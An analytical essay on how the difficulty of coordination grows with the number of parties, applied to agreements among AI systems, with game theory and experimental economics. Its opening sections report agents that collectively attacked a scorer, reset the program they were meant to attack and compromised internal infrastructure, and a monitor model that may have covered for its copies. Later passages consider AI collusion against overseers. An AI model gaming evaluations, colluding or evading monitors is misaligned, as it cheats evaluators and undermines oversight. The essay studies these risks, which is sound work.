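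The agents also shared a mistaken belief that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. They had inferred this from the research paper on ExploitGym, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version made no such check. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce answers that would have passed, but hundreds of them spent days trying to defeat the check they expected. A more varied group might have included an agent that simply submitted the answer to see what happened. Their shared weights may not be the only cause, since the agents also read one another's messages, and people who talk only to each other can come to share an error too.

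On the other hand, the agents had many of the troubles that separate people have. They developed rules for shared equipment that let an agent claim ownership, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. The rules sometimes worked well. In one team, the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate had a backup but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was allowed to write to that location. The teammate announced a countdown, heard no objection and restored the file. The owner thanked it after coming back.

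In other cases, agents ignored requests to hold off or overwrote one another's work. One announced a high-stakes plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Another found that someone had changed its files and considered in its reasoning whether the culprit was reckless or malicious.

The agents also had to prove who they were, because anyone could post under any name. On July 13, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check whether two messages came from the same sender. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had adopted signatures and sent 429 signed messages, though at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The need for signatures suggests that these copies were not a single agent in any useful sense.

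### Why they helped one another

The researchers had an AI model classify the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
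| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. Taken at face value, the classifications suggest that most agents joined because they hoped to find something useful for their own task. One agent's passing score did not lower another's, so agents lost little by sharing what they found. The attack was therefore mainly a teamwork problem, and it is weak evidence about whether the same agents would have kept a deal when they could gain by breaking it.

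Agents faced a harder test when helping the group put their own tasks at risk. Some experiments could permanently break an agent's setup, or could only run after the agent had submitted its work and would no longer be around to learn the result. Agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for these experiments, and other agents actively recruited such volunteers. Salib's account of self-referential goals implies that very few agents would volunteer. The researchers found a number of them and didn't notice any free riding, although agents did prefer work that also helped with their own task.

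Many of the volunteers believed they had little to lose, though, because they assumed that they had already seen an answer they weren't supposed to see and that the scorer would disqualify them for it. One with a very large budget left hesitated before agreeing to end its run for the others' benefit. It concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another promised to run a risky experiment, tried to put it off for two hours, and apparently gave in after a recruiter told it that the result could save hundreds of others.

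The agent that first proposed one of these experiments set up a more ambitious version of its own, but removed it minutes before submitting because it decided that the risk to its task was too high for what the group would learn. These agents were weighing their own success against the group's, which suggests that they distinguished between themselves and their copies.

Training may explain the helpfulness better than shared weights do. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, but the investigation did not pursue this possibility. If so, they might have helped an unrelated model just as readily. Nearly all the agents on the board were copies of one model, and the rest came from the same company, so there is no comparison group of unrelated models. A controlled game could provide a comparison by telling a model that its partner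 is a copy in some rounds and a rival company's model in others, while keeping the payoffs the same.

This evidence also does not show that copies always find each other and cooperate, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and the 1,200 are the ones that used the board. The investigators warn that they may have overestimated how well the agents coordinated. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. A small share of the agents under investigation were also copies of Sol, and METR could not rule out that it had covered for them.

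### Who could speak for the copies?

For a restraint agreement, the useful number is how many parties could break it on their own. Training a large new model takes many chips, usually controlled by one company, and a single copy among 30,000 normally couldn't start such a run unnoticed. If each laboratory kept firm control of its chips, four laboratories with 30,000 copies each would be closer to four parties than to 120,000, even if the copies disagreed. The number could grow if copies got around those controls, as they did in July, when OpenAI says its models compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure. It would also grow if the agreement covered smaller improvements, such as better tools or instructions, which one copy might be able to make for itself.

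A rival system that reached an agreement with one of the July agents would have had no assurance that the rest would honour it. Even the most active organiser could only send requests, which other agents sometimes ignored. The organisers were also short-lived. Early on July 12 a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside shut them down. By then, all eleven agents that the investigators' AI had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped running.

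A new copy would have the same weights as the copy that made a promise, but it would not remember the promise. In July, only what the agents had written down lasted. After July 13, a later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the signing scheme, though most of the agents that had devised the board's other customs were no longer running.

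## How does the difficulty of coordinating grow with the number of parties, in theory?

How fast the difficulty grows depends on what the parties have to do. Going from four parties to 120,000 would make some tasks enormously harder, barely change others, and make a few kinds of coordination easier. The table gives six measures for groups of different sizes, and the values depend heavily on simplifying assumptions.

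| Number of parties | 2 | 3 | 7 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that might need to talk | 1 | 3 | 21 | 190 | 4,950 |
| Links needed with a coordinator | 1 | 2 | 6 | 19 | 99 |
| Chance that all comply, if each does with probability 95% | 90% | 86% | 70% | 36% | 0.6% |
| Weight on the next period that keeps sellers from cheating | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Trust needed in each other party in a stag hunt | 50% | 71% | 89% | 96% | 99.3% |
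| Liars the group can withstand without signatures | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 33 |

### Talking to everyone

Each of *n* parties can pair up with *n* − 1 others. The product *n*(*n* − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Doubling a large group therefore roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The 30,000 agents on Anthropic's platform would form about 450 million pairs.

If one member acts as coordinator and the rest talk only to it, *n* − 1 links are enough. The coordinator then has to read everything, but a hierarchy can spread the work. If each agent passes messages to ten below it, a message from the top reaches all 30,000 agents in five steps. Large groups with a shared aim can therefore keep the amount of communication fairly low, as armies and companies do.

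Rivals may not accept the same coordinator, because it could misreport one side's offer to the other. They may also want to inspect one another directly, and the number of possible inspections grows roughly with the square of the number of parties.

### When one breach is enough

Suppose an agreement fails if any party breaks it, and each party keeps it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then all *n* parties keep it with probability *pⁿ*. If *p* is 95%, seven parties all keep the agreement about 70% of the time, and a hundred almost never do. For a hundred parties to have a 90% chance of all keeping it, *p* would have to be about 99.9%.

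Lengthening an agreement has the same effect as adding parties to it. If each party has a 95% chance of complying in any given year, a ten-year pause between two parties is as likely to fail as a one-year pause among twenty.

The decline comes from requiring every party to comply. If an agreement among twenty parties could survive two breaches, its chance of holding would rise from 36% to 92%. With a hundred parties and ten permitted breaches, it would be 99%. An agreement that tolerates breaches by a tenth of its members therefore becomes more likely to hold as it grows, because the share that cheats becomes more predictable.

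A few breaches of a restraint agreement would do little harm if the other parties could find and stop a single system that had started to improve itself, but even one would be too many if that system would soon be stronger than all of them together.

### Olson's argument about shares

These probabilities leave out why anyone would cheat. Economists call the prisoner's dilemma with many players a public goods game. Each of *N* players can pay *c* into a common project. Each payment produces a benefit *b*, which all *N* players share equally, so the contributor gets *b*/*N* back and has a net cost of *c* − *b*/*N*. *Cooperation risk and Nash equilibrium* (2018) calls this net cost the cooperation risk.

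Suppose *c* is 10 and *b* is 15. If everyone contributes, each player gains 5, whatever the size of the group. But contributing lowers a player's own payoff by 2.5 in a group of two, 7.9 in a group of seven and 9.9 in a group of a hundred. Most of the increase comes while the group is still small, since the reduction can never exceed 10.

The economist Mancur Olson made this dilution central to *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), his book on why groups often fail to act in their common interest. In a small group, one member may get enough of the benefit to be willing to pay the whole cost. If a common good is worth 100 in total and costs 30, it is worth 50 to each of two equal members, so either would buy it alone. With seven equal members, it is worth only about 14 to each, so none of them would. Large groups also cost more to organise. Olson concluded that they usually need compulsion,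 or rewards that go only to contributors.

His argument about shares assumes that each member gets less as the group grows. Some goods lose nothing when more people use them, such as a mathematical proof or a method for aligning AI. A contributor gets the same benefit from them in a group of any size, and the total benefit grows with the group. The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell argued in 1988 that size has the opposite effect for goods like these, because a larger group is more likely to include a few members with enough interest and resources to provide the good for everyone. If each member has a 5% chance of being willing and able to do this, a group of seven has a 30% chance of including at least one such member, and a group of a hundred has a 99% chance.

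This reply relies on differences between members. If all are alike, each may wait for another to act. Suppose that one volunteer can bring everyone a benefit of 10 at a personal cost of 2. In the equilibrium where all players volunteer with the same probability, each is indifferent between volunteering and waiting, which requires a 20% chance that no one else volunteers. With two players, each volunteers 80% of the time, so nobody does in 4% of cases. With a hundred, each volunteers less than 2% of the time, and nobody does in almost 20% of cases. *Threshold games and cooperation on multiplayer graphs* (2016) finds a similar decline in a model that needs two cooperators whatever the group's size. Larger groups are less likely to supply two, even though they have more members.

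Sabotaging human AI research, which Salib thinks AI systems might do, is a volunteer's problem of this kind. An agreement to hold back fits neither Olson's argument nor the reply to it very well. One party's safety from a dangerous successor doesn't reduce another's, but even a party that values this safety highly can't provide it alone, because every party has to hold back.

### Punishing cheats

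Parties who deal with each other repeatedly can punish a breach later. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) work out how the number of parties affects this in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission on how competing firms can keep prices high without an explicit agreement.

In their simplest case, *n* sellers offer the same product at the same cost and divide a total profit of π equally in each period. The letter δ stands for the weight they put on the next period, so that €1 then is worth €δ now. Keeping the price high forever is worth

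(π/*n*) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (*n*(1 − δ))

to each seller. A seller that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole π once. The others then cut their prices to cost for good, and nobody makes a profit again. Keeping the agreement is therefore at least as good as cheating when π / (*n*(1 − δ)) ≥ π, or

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

With more sellers, each has a smaller share to lose and more to take from the others. If δ is 0.6, two equal sellers can keep the monopoly price but three cannot. Unequal shares make that price harder to keep. A seller with a tenth of the market needs a δ of at least 0.9, just as each of ten equal sellers would, even if it has only one rival.

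Detecting cheating quickly can make up for large numbers of parties. If the interest rate is 10% a year and sellers notice cheating only after a year, at most 11 equal sellers can keep the agreement. If they notice after a month, up to 126 can. AI systems that could check one another every hour would easily meet this condition.

The formula applies less clearly to a restraint agreement. It contains 1/*n* because a cheating seller takes everyone else's share. In the prisoner's dilemma between systems A and B, each scored 3 if both kept the deal and 1 if both raced, while a system that cheated alone scored 5. If those scores stayed the same in a larger group, and one breach led everyone to race from then on, the required δ would be 0.5 for any number of systems. The reward for breaking the agreement first would grow with the group only if the winner took what the others had.

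A more serious problem is the assumption that the sellers can always punish a cheat. A system that has improved itself may soon be too strong for the others to punish, and then it doesn't matter how much it values the future.

Sellers also have to settle on a price before they can keep to it. Ivaldi and colleagues think this too gets harder as the number of sellers grows, particularly when the sellers differ, but they note that economists had written little about it.

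### Trust in a larger stag hunt

In a stag hunt, nobody wants to cheat if they can trust everyone else to cooperate, but that trust becomes harder to establish as the number of players grows. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) compares several theories of the *n*-player version. In its games, the safe choice gives a fixed payoff, and the payoff from the risky choice rises with the number of players who make it.

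Suppose the safe choice pays 1, and joint action pays 2 if everyone takes part and nothing otherwise. If a player thinks that each of the other *n* − 1 will take part with probability *q*, independently, joint action is worth 2*q*ⁿ⁻¹ on average. That is more than 1 when

*q* > 0.5^(1/(*n* − 1)).

The player always needs a 50% chance that all the others will take part. This requires being 50% sure of the partner when there is only one, but 99.3% sure of each partner when there are 99.

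The same calculation applies to Salib's fearful systems, with *q* now standing for the chance that A's successor would share A's aims. With only A and B, A holds back if the chance that B will hold back is above *q*/(3 − 4*q*). In a larger group where a single defector makes restraint fail, A holds back only if the chance that all the others will hold back is above that same threshold.

| Number of systems | 2 | 3 | 7 | 20 | 100 |
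|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust needed in each, if the successor has a 50% chance of sharing A's aims | 50% | 71% | 89% | 96% | 99.3% |
| Trust needed in each, if that chance is 20% | 9% | 30% | 67% | 88% | 98% |

Strong fear of a successor greatly affects coordination between two systems but barely affects it among a hundred. This supports Salib's view that the first few systems have an advantage, at least if one defector is enough to ruin the agreement.

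Everyone joining and everyone playing safe are both equilibria, so we can't tell from the equilibria alone which outcome a group will reach. With two players, the selection rules that van Damme and Carlsson compare all favour joint action when the payoff from playing safe is less than half the payoff from successful joint action. With more than two players, the rules generally give different answers.

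One rule, taken from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, assumes that each player is unsure whether the others will all join or all stay out, with every degree of confidence equally likely. If the safe choice pays a fraction *x* of the joint reward, each player joins with probability 1 − *x*. When success needs all *n* players, the rule favours joint action only if *x* is less than (1 − *x*)ⁿ⁻¹. The safe choice therefore has to pay less than 38% of the joint reward with three players, less than 22% with seven and only about 3% with a hundred.

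Another rule, from Werner Güth, has each player expect all the others to make the same choice as one another. The cutoff then stays at one half for any number of players. Van Damme and Carlsson find this somewhat counterintuitive. It is counterintuitive for a crowd of strangers, but the rule may be more accurate for copies of one model. Harsanyi and Selten's full theory also gives priority to an outcome that is better for everyone, so it would choose joint action in a group of any size.

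All these results change if joint action needs only a few participants. De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni give the example of an online platform for language practice in *Group size as selection device* (2026). Joining is worth 1 if at least one other person joins and 0 otherwise, while staying out is worth 0.6. One person in seven always joins, one in seven never does, and the rest are undecided. The undecided stay out if people expect fewer than about 1.07 potential members, and they all join if people expect more than about 6.4, because someone who always joins is then likely to be there. Between those numbers either outcome is possible, but slight uncertainty about the expected number leaves only one.

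De Sinopoli and colleagues call this an emboldening effect of group size. It would help AI systems plot against their overseers if the plot needed only three willing systems and could ignore the rest. A larger population could therefore make it harder for systems to agree on restraint and easier for them to collude.

### Bargaining when each party hides what it wants

Members of a group may not know how much an agreement is worth to the others. Suppose each system has an equal chance of gaining 3 from a pause or losing 1, and only the system itself knows which. A system that is close to solving alignment might lose. The pause requires every system's consent, so the winners offer to compensate each loser with 1, perhaps in computing time, and contribute equally to the total.

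With two systems, a winner does best by being honest. If the other is a loser, the winner pays 1 and keeps 2. If both are winners, each keeps the full 3, so honesty averages 2.5. Posing as a loser would average only 2. The winner would get 4 if the other is a winner, but if the other is a loser, there would be no deal because nobody would offer to pay.

With three systems, a winner already gets more by lying under this scheme (3) than by being honest (2.25). With a hundred, an honest winner keeps about 2 and a liar gets about 4, because one lie almost never stops the deal. But if every winner lies for this reason, nobody offers to pay and the deal fails, even though it would almost certainly have benefited the group as a whole.

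A cleverer scheme might work for three members, but in a very large group the problem is hard to avoid. One member's claim hardly affects whether the deal goes ahead, so each member makes whatever claim brings the best payment. The scheme can remove the incentive to make false claims only by paying everyone nearly the same. Since losers need at least 1 each, everyone must get about 1, which leaves nobody to fund the payments.

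Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) prove a general version in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*. If everyone must agree and the members' private values are independent, the chance that they accept an efficient proposal goes to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows the proposal is efficient. The result contradicts a common reading of the Coase theorem, that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient outcome.

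Systems would avoid this problem if they could prove their goals to one another or decide by majority vote. But a majority can't make an unwilling rival stop training unless it can enforce its decision.

### Working out a stable deal

Finding an agreement that nobody wants to break can also be computationally hard. The folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games, shows that patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. If a player deviates, the others punish it as severely as they can.

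With two players there is only one punisher, and a computer can quickly work out its best strategy. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues showed in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2007) that the problem is harder with three players, because the two punishers have to choose strategies that work well together. Finding the harshest combination can be as hard as colouring a network with three colours so that no two linked points match, a problem that no known method always solves quickly.

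Finding a stable outcome that doesn't need the harshest punishment can also be hard. Borgs and colleagues take any two-player game and add a third player, a "kibitzer", who points at one of the others and suggests a different move. If the move would have been better, that player pays the kibitzer the difference. The kibitzer can make a profit unless the original two are in equilibrium, so finding an equilibrium of the repeated three-player game requires finding one for the original game. Computer scientists believe that no fast method can do that for every two-player game.

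The difficulty begins at three players and grows with the number of moves each has. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) still cites this work to explain why a fast method for two players doesn't extend to three or more.

But these results cover the worst case, and many games are easy. For example, a person can find the cooperative equilibrium of a repeated prisoner's dilemma without a computer. Borgs and colleagues also show that the harshest punishment is easy to approximate when each player has only a few moves and cares only how many others choose each one. A simple choice between holding back and self-improving would usually meet these conditions, but a detailed treaty on chips, copies and inspections might not.

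*The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) replies that the problem becomes manageable if the players have limited computing power and can encrypt messages. Punishers can then coordinate in secret, so the player they are punishing can't predict their moves. AI systems would be well suited to coordinating this way.

### Agreeing when some parties lie

A group may include members that malfunction or lie. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagine a commander who sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger. The commander or any of the lieutenants may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must all do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow his order.

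With three generals, one traitor is enough to make this impossible. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the other lieutenant claims to have heard "retreat". Either the other lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders. The first lieutenant can't tell which, so he has to obey the commander in case the commander is loyal. The other lieutenant reasons the same way, so if the commander is the traitor, one attacks and the other retreats.

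With four generals, each lieutenant can tell the other two what he heard and follow the majority. If one lieutenant lies, the commander's order still gets two votes out of three. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants all have the same reports and reach the same decision.

In general, a group needs more than 3*f* members to cope with *f* traitors. If a smaller group could do it, three generals could each play the parts of about a third of its members and so cope with one traitor, which is impossible.

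A larger group can therefore withstand more traitors, but it needs many more messages to do so. The generals' method takes 9 messages with four generals including one traitor, 156 with seven including two, and about 275 million with twenty including six, though later algorithms need far fewer.

Unforgeable signatures remove the one-third limit. A lieutenant who receives two different orders signed by the commander can show them to the others as proof that the commander is a traitor, so the loyal generals can agree even when one of only three is a traitor. Some agents on the July message board also used signatures.

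But this kind of consensus only ensures that the loyal members act alike. In a group of a hundred systems, the 67 loyal ones could agree to pause despite 33 traitors, who could all go on improving themselves.

### What changes with shared aims, copies or a coordinator

| Source of difficulty | Does it require conflicting aims? | Does it assume independence? | Can a trusted coordinator remove it? |
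|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | No | No | Mostly |
| Everyone must comply | No, accidents are enough | Yes | Only if it controls the parties |
| Shrinking shares of a common good | Yes | No | Only if it can charge or penalise them |
| Temptation to cheat in repeated dealing | Yes | No | Only if it can punish |
| Trust in a stag hunt | No | Yes | Largely |
| Hidden values | Yes | Yes | No, if everyone can still refuse |
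| Computing a stable deal | Yes | Yes, in how players randomise | Largely |
| Liars and faults | No | No | Only if it is never faulty itself |

The results that assume independence would change if the parties were copies of one model. If a hundred copies always acted alike and each complied 95% of the time, all of them would comply 95% of the time, compared with 0.6% if they acted independently. In the stag hunt, a copy would need only 50% confidence that the rest would join, however many there were. Copies with the same private values would have nothing to hide from each other when bargaining.

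The one-third limit on liars holds whether or not members fail independently, but in practice people rely on independence when they expect most members to be sound. If all the copies share a flaw, they can all become faulty at once.

In a stag hunt, a coordinator can collect commitments and start the joint action only when everyone has signed up. It can also privately tell each player what to do, which makes a stable deal much easier to compute. When the parties' values are hidden, they can lie to the coordinator just as they can to each other. To deal with cheating, the coordinator needs the power to punish, and the parties then have to worry about what else it might do with that power.

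## What have experiments with people and pricing programs shown about group size?

Economists have tested several of these predictions on people playing for small sums of money. The effect of group size is largest in a game where nobody has a reason to cheat.

In the minimum-effort game, each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, were the first to run it as an experiment. In a later version with slightly lower payoffs, each player receives, in dollars,

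0.20 + 0.20 × (lowest number anyone picks) − 0.10 × (own number).

Each player picks a number from 1 to 7. Everyone gets $0.90 if all pick 7 and $0.30 if all pick 1, but a player who picks 7 when someone else picks 1 loses $0.30. If all players pick the same number, none of them can gain by switching alone, so the game is a stag hunt with seven levels instead of two. If the others will each pick either 7 or 1, a player needs to be as confident in them to choose 7 as to choose joint action in the earlier stag hunt. That means 50% confidence that a single partner will pick 7, or about 94% confidence in each of eleven partners.

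The later version comes from Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, which also collects the results of earlier experiments. The table shows the lowest number in each group in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest number was 7 | Lowest number was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
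| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Van Huyck and colleagues ran the seven largest groups, and in all seven the lowest number chosen was 1 in every round after the third. No large group recovered once its lowest number fell to 1. Di Girolamo (2015) later compared groups of three and six over ten rounds and also found that the smaller groups coordinated more easily.

In this game, most of the decline in coordination occurs at the group sizes that Salib has in mind. Pairs nearly always reach the best outcome, but fewer than one in five groups of three do, and groups of six never do, so the advantage of small groups is largely limited to pairs.

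The players could not talk, though, and the pairs in the table kept the same partner throughout, so each player could learn to rely on the other. Weber notes that talking helps small groups but that large ones have trouble coordinating even when they can communicate.

### Groups that grow slowly

Weber suspected that large organisations manage to coordinate partly because few of them start out large. He tested this with students in groups of twelve. In nine sessions, two students played the minimum-effort game while the other ten watched and then joined, nearly always one at a time. Everyone knew the schedule in advance, and newcomers had seen the lowest number chosen in every earlier round. In three more sessions, the waiting students sat in another room and joined without knowing what had happened. Five control groups played with all twelve members from the start.

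The lowest number fell to 1 in every control group. The groups that grew did better, but only when newcomers knew the history.

| Lowest number when the group first reached twelve | Sessions where newcomers knew the history | Sessions where they did not |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 to 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |

A third of the informed groups reached full size without losing anything, which had not happened in any earlier experiment with large groups, but another third failed completely. The sample is small. When Weber treated each session as one observation, the difference between informed groups and controls was only weakly significant (*p* about 0.1).

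Even groups that had been doing well were at risk when they grew. The lowest number dropped 34 times, 24 of them in rounds when someone joined. One group seems to have come to expect a drop of one each time it grew, and several members began lowering their numbers in advance. In a follow-up experiment, Weber let participants acting as managers decide how fast to add people. All four added people too fast, and the lowest number fell. Two of them started again more slowly and built groups of twelve that coordinated on 6 and 7.

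Without the history, coordination began to fail by the time the group had four members, and the lowest number picked was 1 by the time it had eight. In each session, at least six of the ten newcomers picked a number below 7 on their first turn, so no single newcomer caused the failure.

In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (2017), Yang, Xu and colleagues let people leave and merge groups in a version of the game where larger groups could earn more. Large, efficient groups formed in most of the communities they studied. The groups that started the process seemed to set a norm of full effort and build trust that nobody would panic at an occasional low number. People who doubted this at first were eventually persuaded.

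An early agreement among AI systems might therefore survive newcomers if they arrive slowly and can see that the agreement has held. But Weber's newcomers had nothing to gain by picking a low number when everyone else picked 7. His experiment shows that a growing group can keep its members' trust, but it is not evidence about newcomers who would profit from breaking the agreement.

### A common fund with a hundred contributors

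In a public goods game, players are always tempted to let others contribute. Olson expected larger groups to provide less of a common good because each member gets a smaller share of it. In *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, Isaac and Walker (1988) tested the effects of group size and share size separately, using groups of four and ten. Larger groups did worse when each member's return from a contribution shrank, but when the return stayed the same, the study found no sign that group size alone did any harm.

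*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) tested groups larger than ten, with up to 100 people. Across 87 experiments with 1,908 participants, each person received 50 tokens in each of ten rounds and divided them between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account earned its owner 1 cent. In the main comparisons, a token in the group account earned every member either 0.30 or 0.75 cents. Since contributors got back less than a cent per token, the selfish choice was always to contribute nothing.

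At 0.75 cents, group size made no visible difference to contributions. At 0.30 cents, groups of 40 and 100 contributed more on average than groups of four and ten. Most participants were students earning extra course credit, with several days between rounds, so the researchers also paid three groups of 40 in cash and ran all their rounds in a single sitting. These groups contributed even more.

One likely reason is that more was at stake in the larger groups. Each token in the group account paid every member 0.30 cents, so it was worth 1.2 cents in total to a group of four and 30 cents to a group of a hundred. If everyone contributed everything, each member would earn an extra $0.10 per round in the small group and $14.50 in the large one, before conversion into course credit. A method for aligning AI would likewise be worth more in total to a larger group.

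The result is less encouraging for a restraint agreement. In the later rounds, groups of a hundred contributed only about 30% to 40% of their tokens. By the last round, nearly 40% of members contributed nothing (including those who forgot to enter a decision, whom the software recorded as giving nothing), while 15% to 20% contributed everything. A common fund still does some good when a third of the tokens go in, but a pause may do none if only a third of the parties observe it.

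### Two sellers, three sellers, four

Experiments on competing sellers come closest to the agreement problem, because all the sellers profit if they hold back, but each profits more by competing while the others hold back. *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) gave the standard result its name. Participants acted as sellers in markets of two to five and chose how much to produce in each of 25 rounds. The more they produced in total, the lower the price. Pairs sometimes restricted output to keep the price up. Markets with three sellers tended to produce about as much as in the one-round Nash equilibrium. Markets with four or five never colluded and sometimes produced more than that.

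Experiments have generally found less collusion as the number of sellers increases. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined earlier experiments with two new ones involving 368 participants. Collusion fell from two sellers to three and again from three to four, whether the firms set prices or quantities and whether or not they were alike. The drop from three to four had previously been in doubt. Individual studies are less consistent. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* mentions one in which groups of two colluded more often than groups of three, but the difference was not significant among managers.

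Larger groups may not learn to collude even with long practice. An earlier experiment had found that markets that were very competitive for the first 25 to 50 rounds slowly became collusive over 1,200 rounds. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated it and got the same result with two sellers. With four sellers, no market became permanently collusive, and average output stayed above the equilibrium level.

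Incentives alone don't easily explain such a sharp fall. In a simple market of this kind, with a straight-line demand curve and equal, constant costs, two sellers who collude raise their profits by 12.5%, and one who then cheats gains a further 12.5% for a single round. With four sellers, both figures are 56%. If a breach ends the collusion for good, the minimum weight sellers must put on the next round's profits to sustain it rises from 0.53 with two sellers to 0.61 with four, which is a small change to account for the difference between collusion and none.

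Trust may explain the rest of the group-size effect. Martinez-Martinez and Normann point out that adding players can make cooperation harder either because it stops being an equilibrium or because it remains one but becomes riskier to attempt. They designed prisoner's dilemmas that hold the first effect constant while the number of players changes, so any effect of group size would come from the added risk. If risk is the main obstacle, a restraint agreement among five AI systems could fail even though all five would have kept it.

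### Programs that set prices

Pricing programs lack human impatience and suspicion, so they offer a partial check on whether the effect of group size is specific to people. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello ran the best-known test in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They used Q-learning, in which a program tries out actions and keeps a running estimate of the profit each one brings in each situation. Their programs chose among 15 prices, remembered only the previous round's prices, and could not communicate. Their behavior usually took hundreds of thousands of rounds to stabilize.

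The researchers measured the programs' gain from collusion on a scale where 0% is the profit under ordinary competition and 100% is the profit of a monopoly.

| Number of programs | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 2 | 85% |
| 3 | 64% |
| 4 | 56% |

Larger groups of these programs also found it harder to keep prices high, but the effect was much smaller than among people. The programs valued profit in the next round at 0.95 times profit in the current one. In the simplest version of the theory, up to 20 equal sellers can keep prices high at that weight, so impatience probably doesn't explain why groups of four did worse. It seems more likely that the programs had trouble finding high prices by trial and error while several others were also experimenting.

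Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. They inferred from price patterns which stations used it. Where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them had apparently adopted the software.

Language models don't need such long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a two-seller market much like Calvano's. They asked the agents to pursue long-run profit and did not mention collusion, yet the agents soon charged more than the competitive price. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices considerably. For example, agents charged less when also told that undercutting a competitor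 usually brings more sales.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li, Tsoukalas and Yuan, 2026) tested how differences among sellers affect collusion, using language models that anyone can download. Matched agents priced 22% above the competitive level. The margin shrank to 10% when the agents differed in patience and to 7% when they had different access to data. Adding more agents broke up the collusion, and so did pairing language models with Q-learning programs. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not break it up, because one tended to lead and the other to follow.

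That result is mixed for self-improving systems from rival companies. They would probably differ in patience and would certainly differ in what they know, but a difference in ability might harm coordination less than one would expect.

### Did the programs really collude?

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a program that is bad at competing will also charge too much. Suppose a Q-learning program tries a low price when its rival's price is also low. It earns little, records the low price as a poor choice and may rarely try it again. If the rival has had the same experience, both can end up with high prices even though neither has learned to punish the other.

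Limits in how the programs learn seem to explain at least some of the high prices. Abada and Lambin argue in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023) that what looks like collusion can come from too little exploration. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022), Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that programs arrived at high prices when they updated only their estimate for the price they had just charged, but became competitive when they also worked out what every other price would have earned. The more sophisticated learners were less collusive in this experiment, the opposite of what one would expect if collusion required skill.

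Calvano and colleagues have a good reply to this objection for their own programs. When they forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both prices gradually rose again over the next several rounds. The second program's response worked as a punishment because it made the first program's cut unprofitable. The programs had learned behaviour that would enforce an agreement, although they had no concept of one.

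Language models produce written reasoning that researchers can examine. Fish and colleagues found that worry about starting a price war contributed to their agents' high prices. That is closer to deliberate restraint, although the agents may also have repeated pricing advice from their training data, and written reasoning is an uncertain guide to what drives a model. The agents' sensitivity to prompt wording also suggests a habit that a different prompt could remove. Such a habit would be a poor basis for an agreement among systems with firm aims.

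### Sellers who can discuss the deal

Neither the Q-learning programs nor most of the human sellers could propose terms to each other. Self-improving systems might be able to, and the closest evidence on the effect of this comes from people. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, compared price-setting markets of various sizes, with and without communication between sellers. Talking raised profits at every size, and it helped most in medium-sized markets. Pairs could often keep prices up without talking, while the largest groups found this hard even when they could talk. Communication thus seems to let larger groups keep a deal, though group size still matters.

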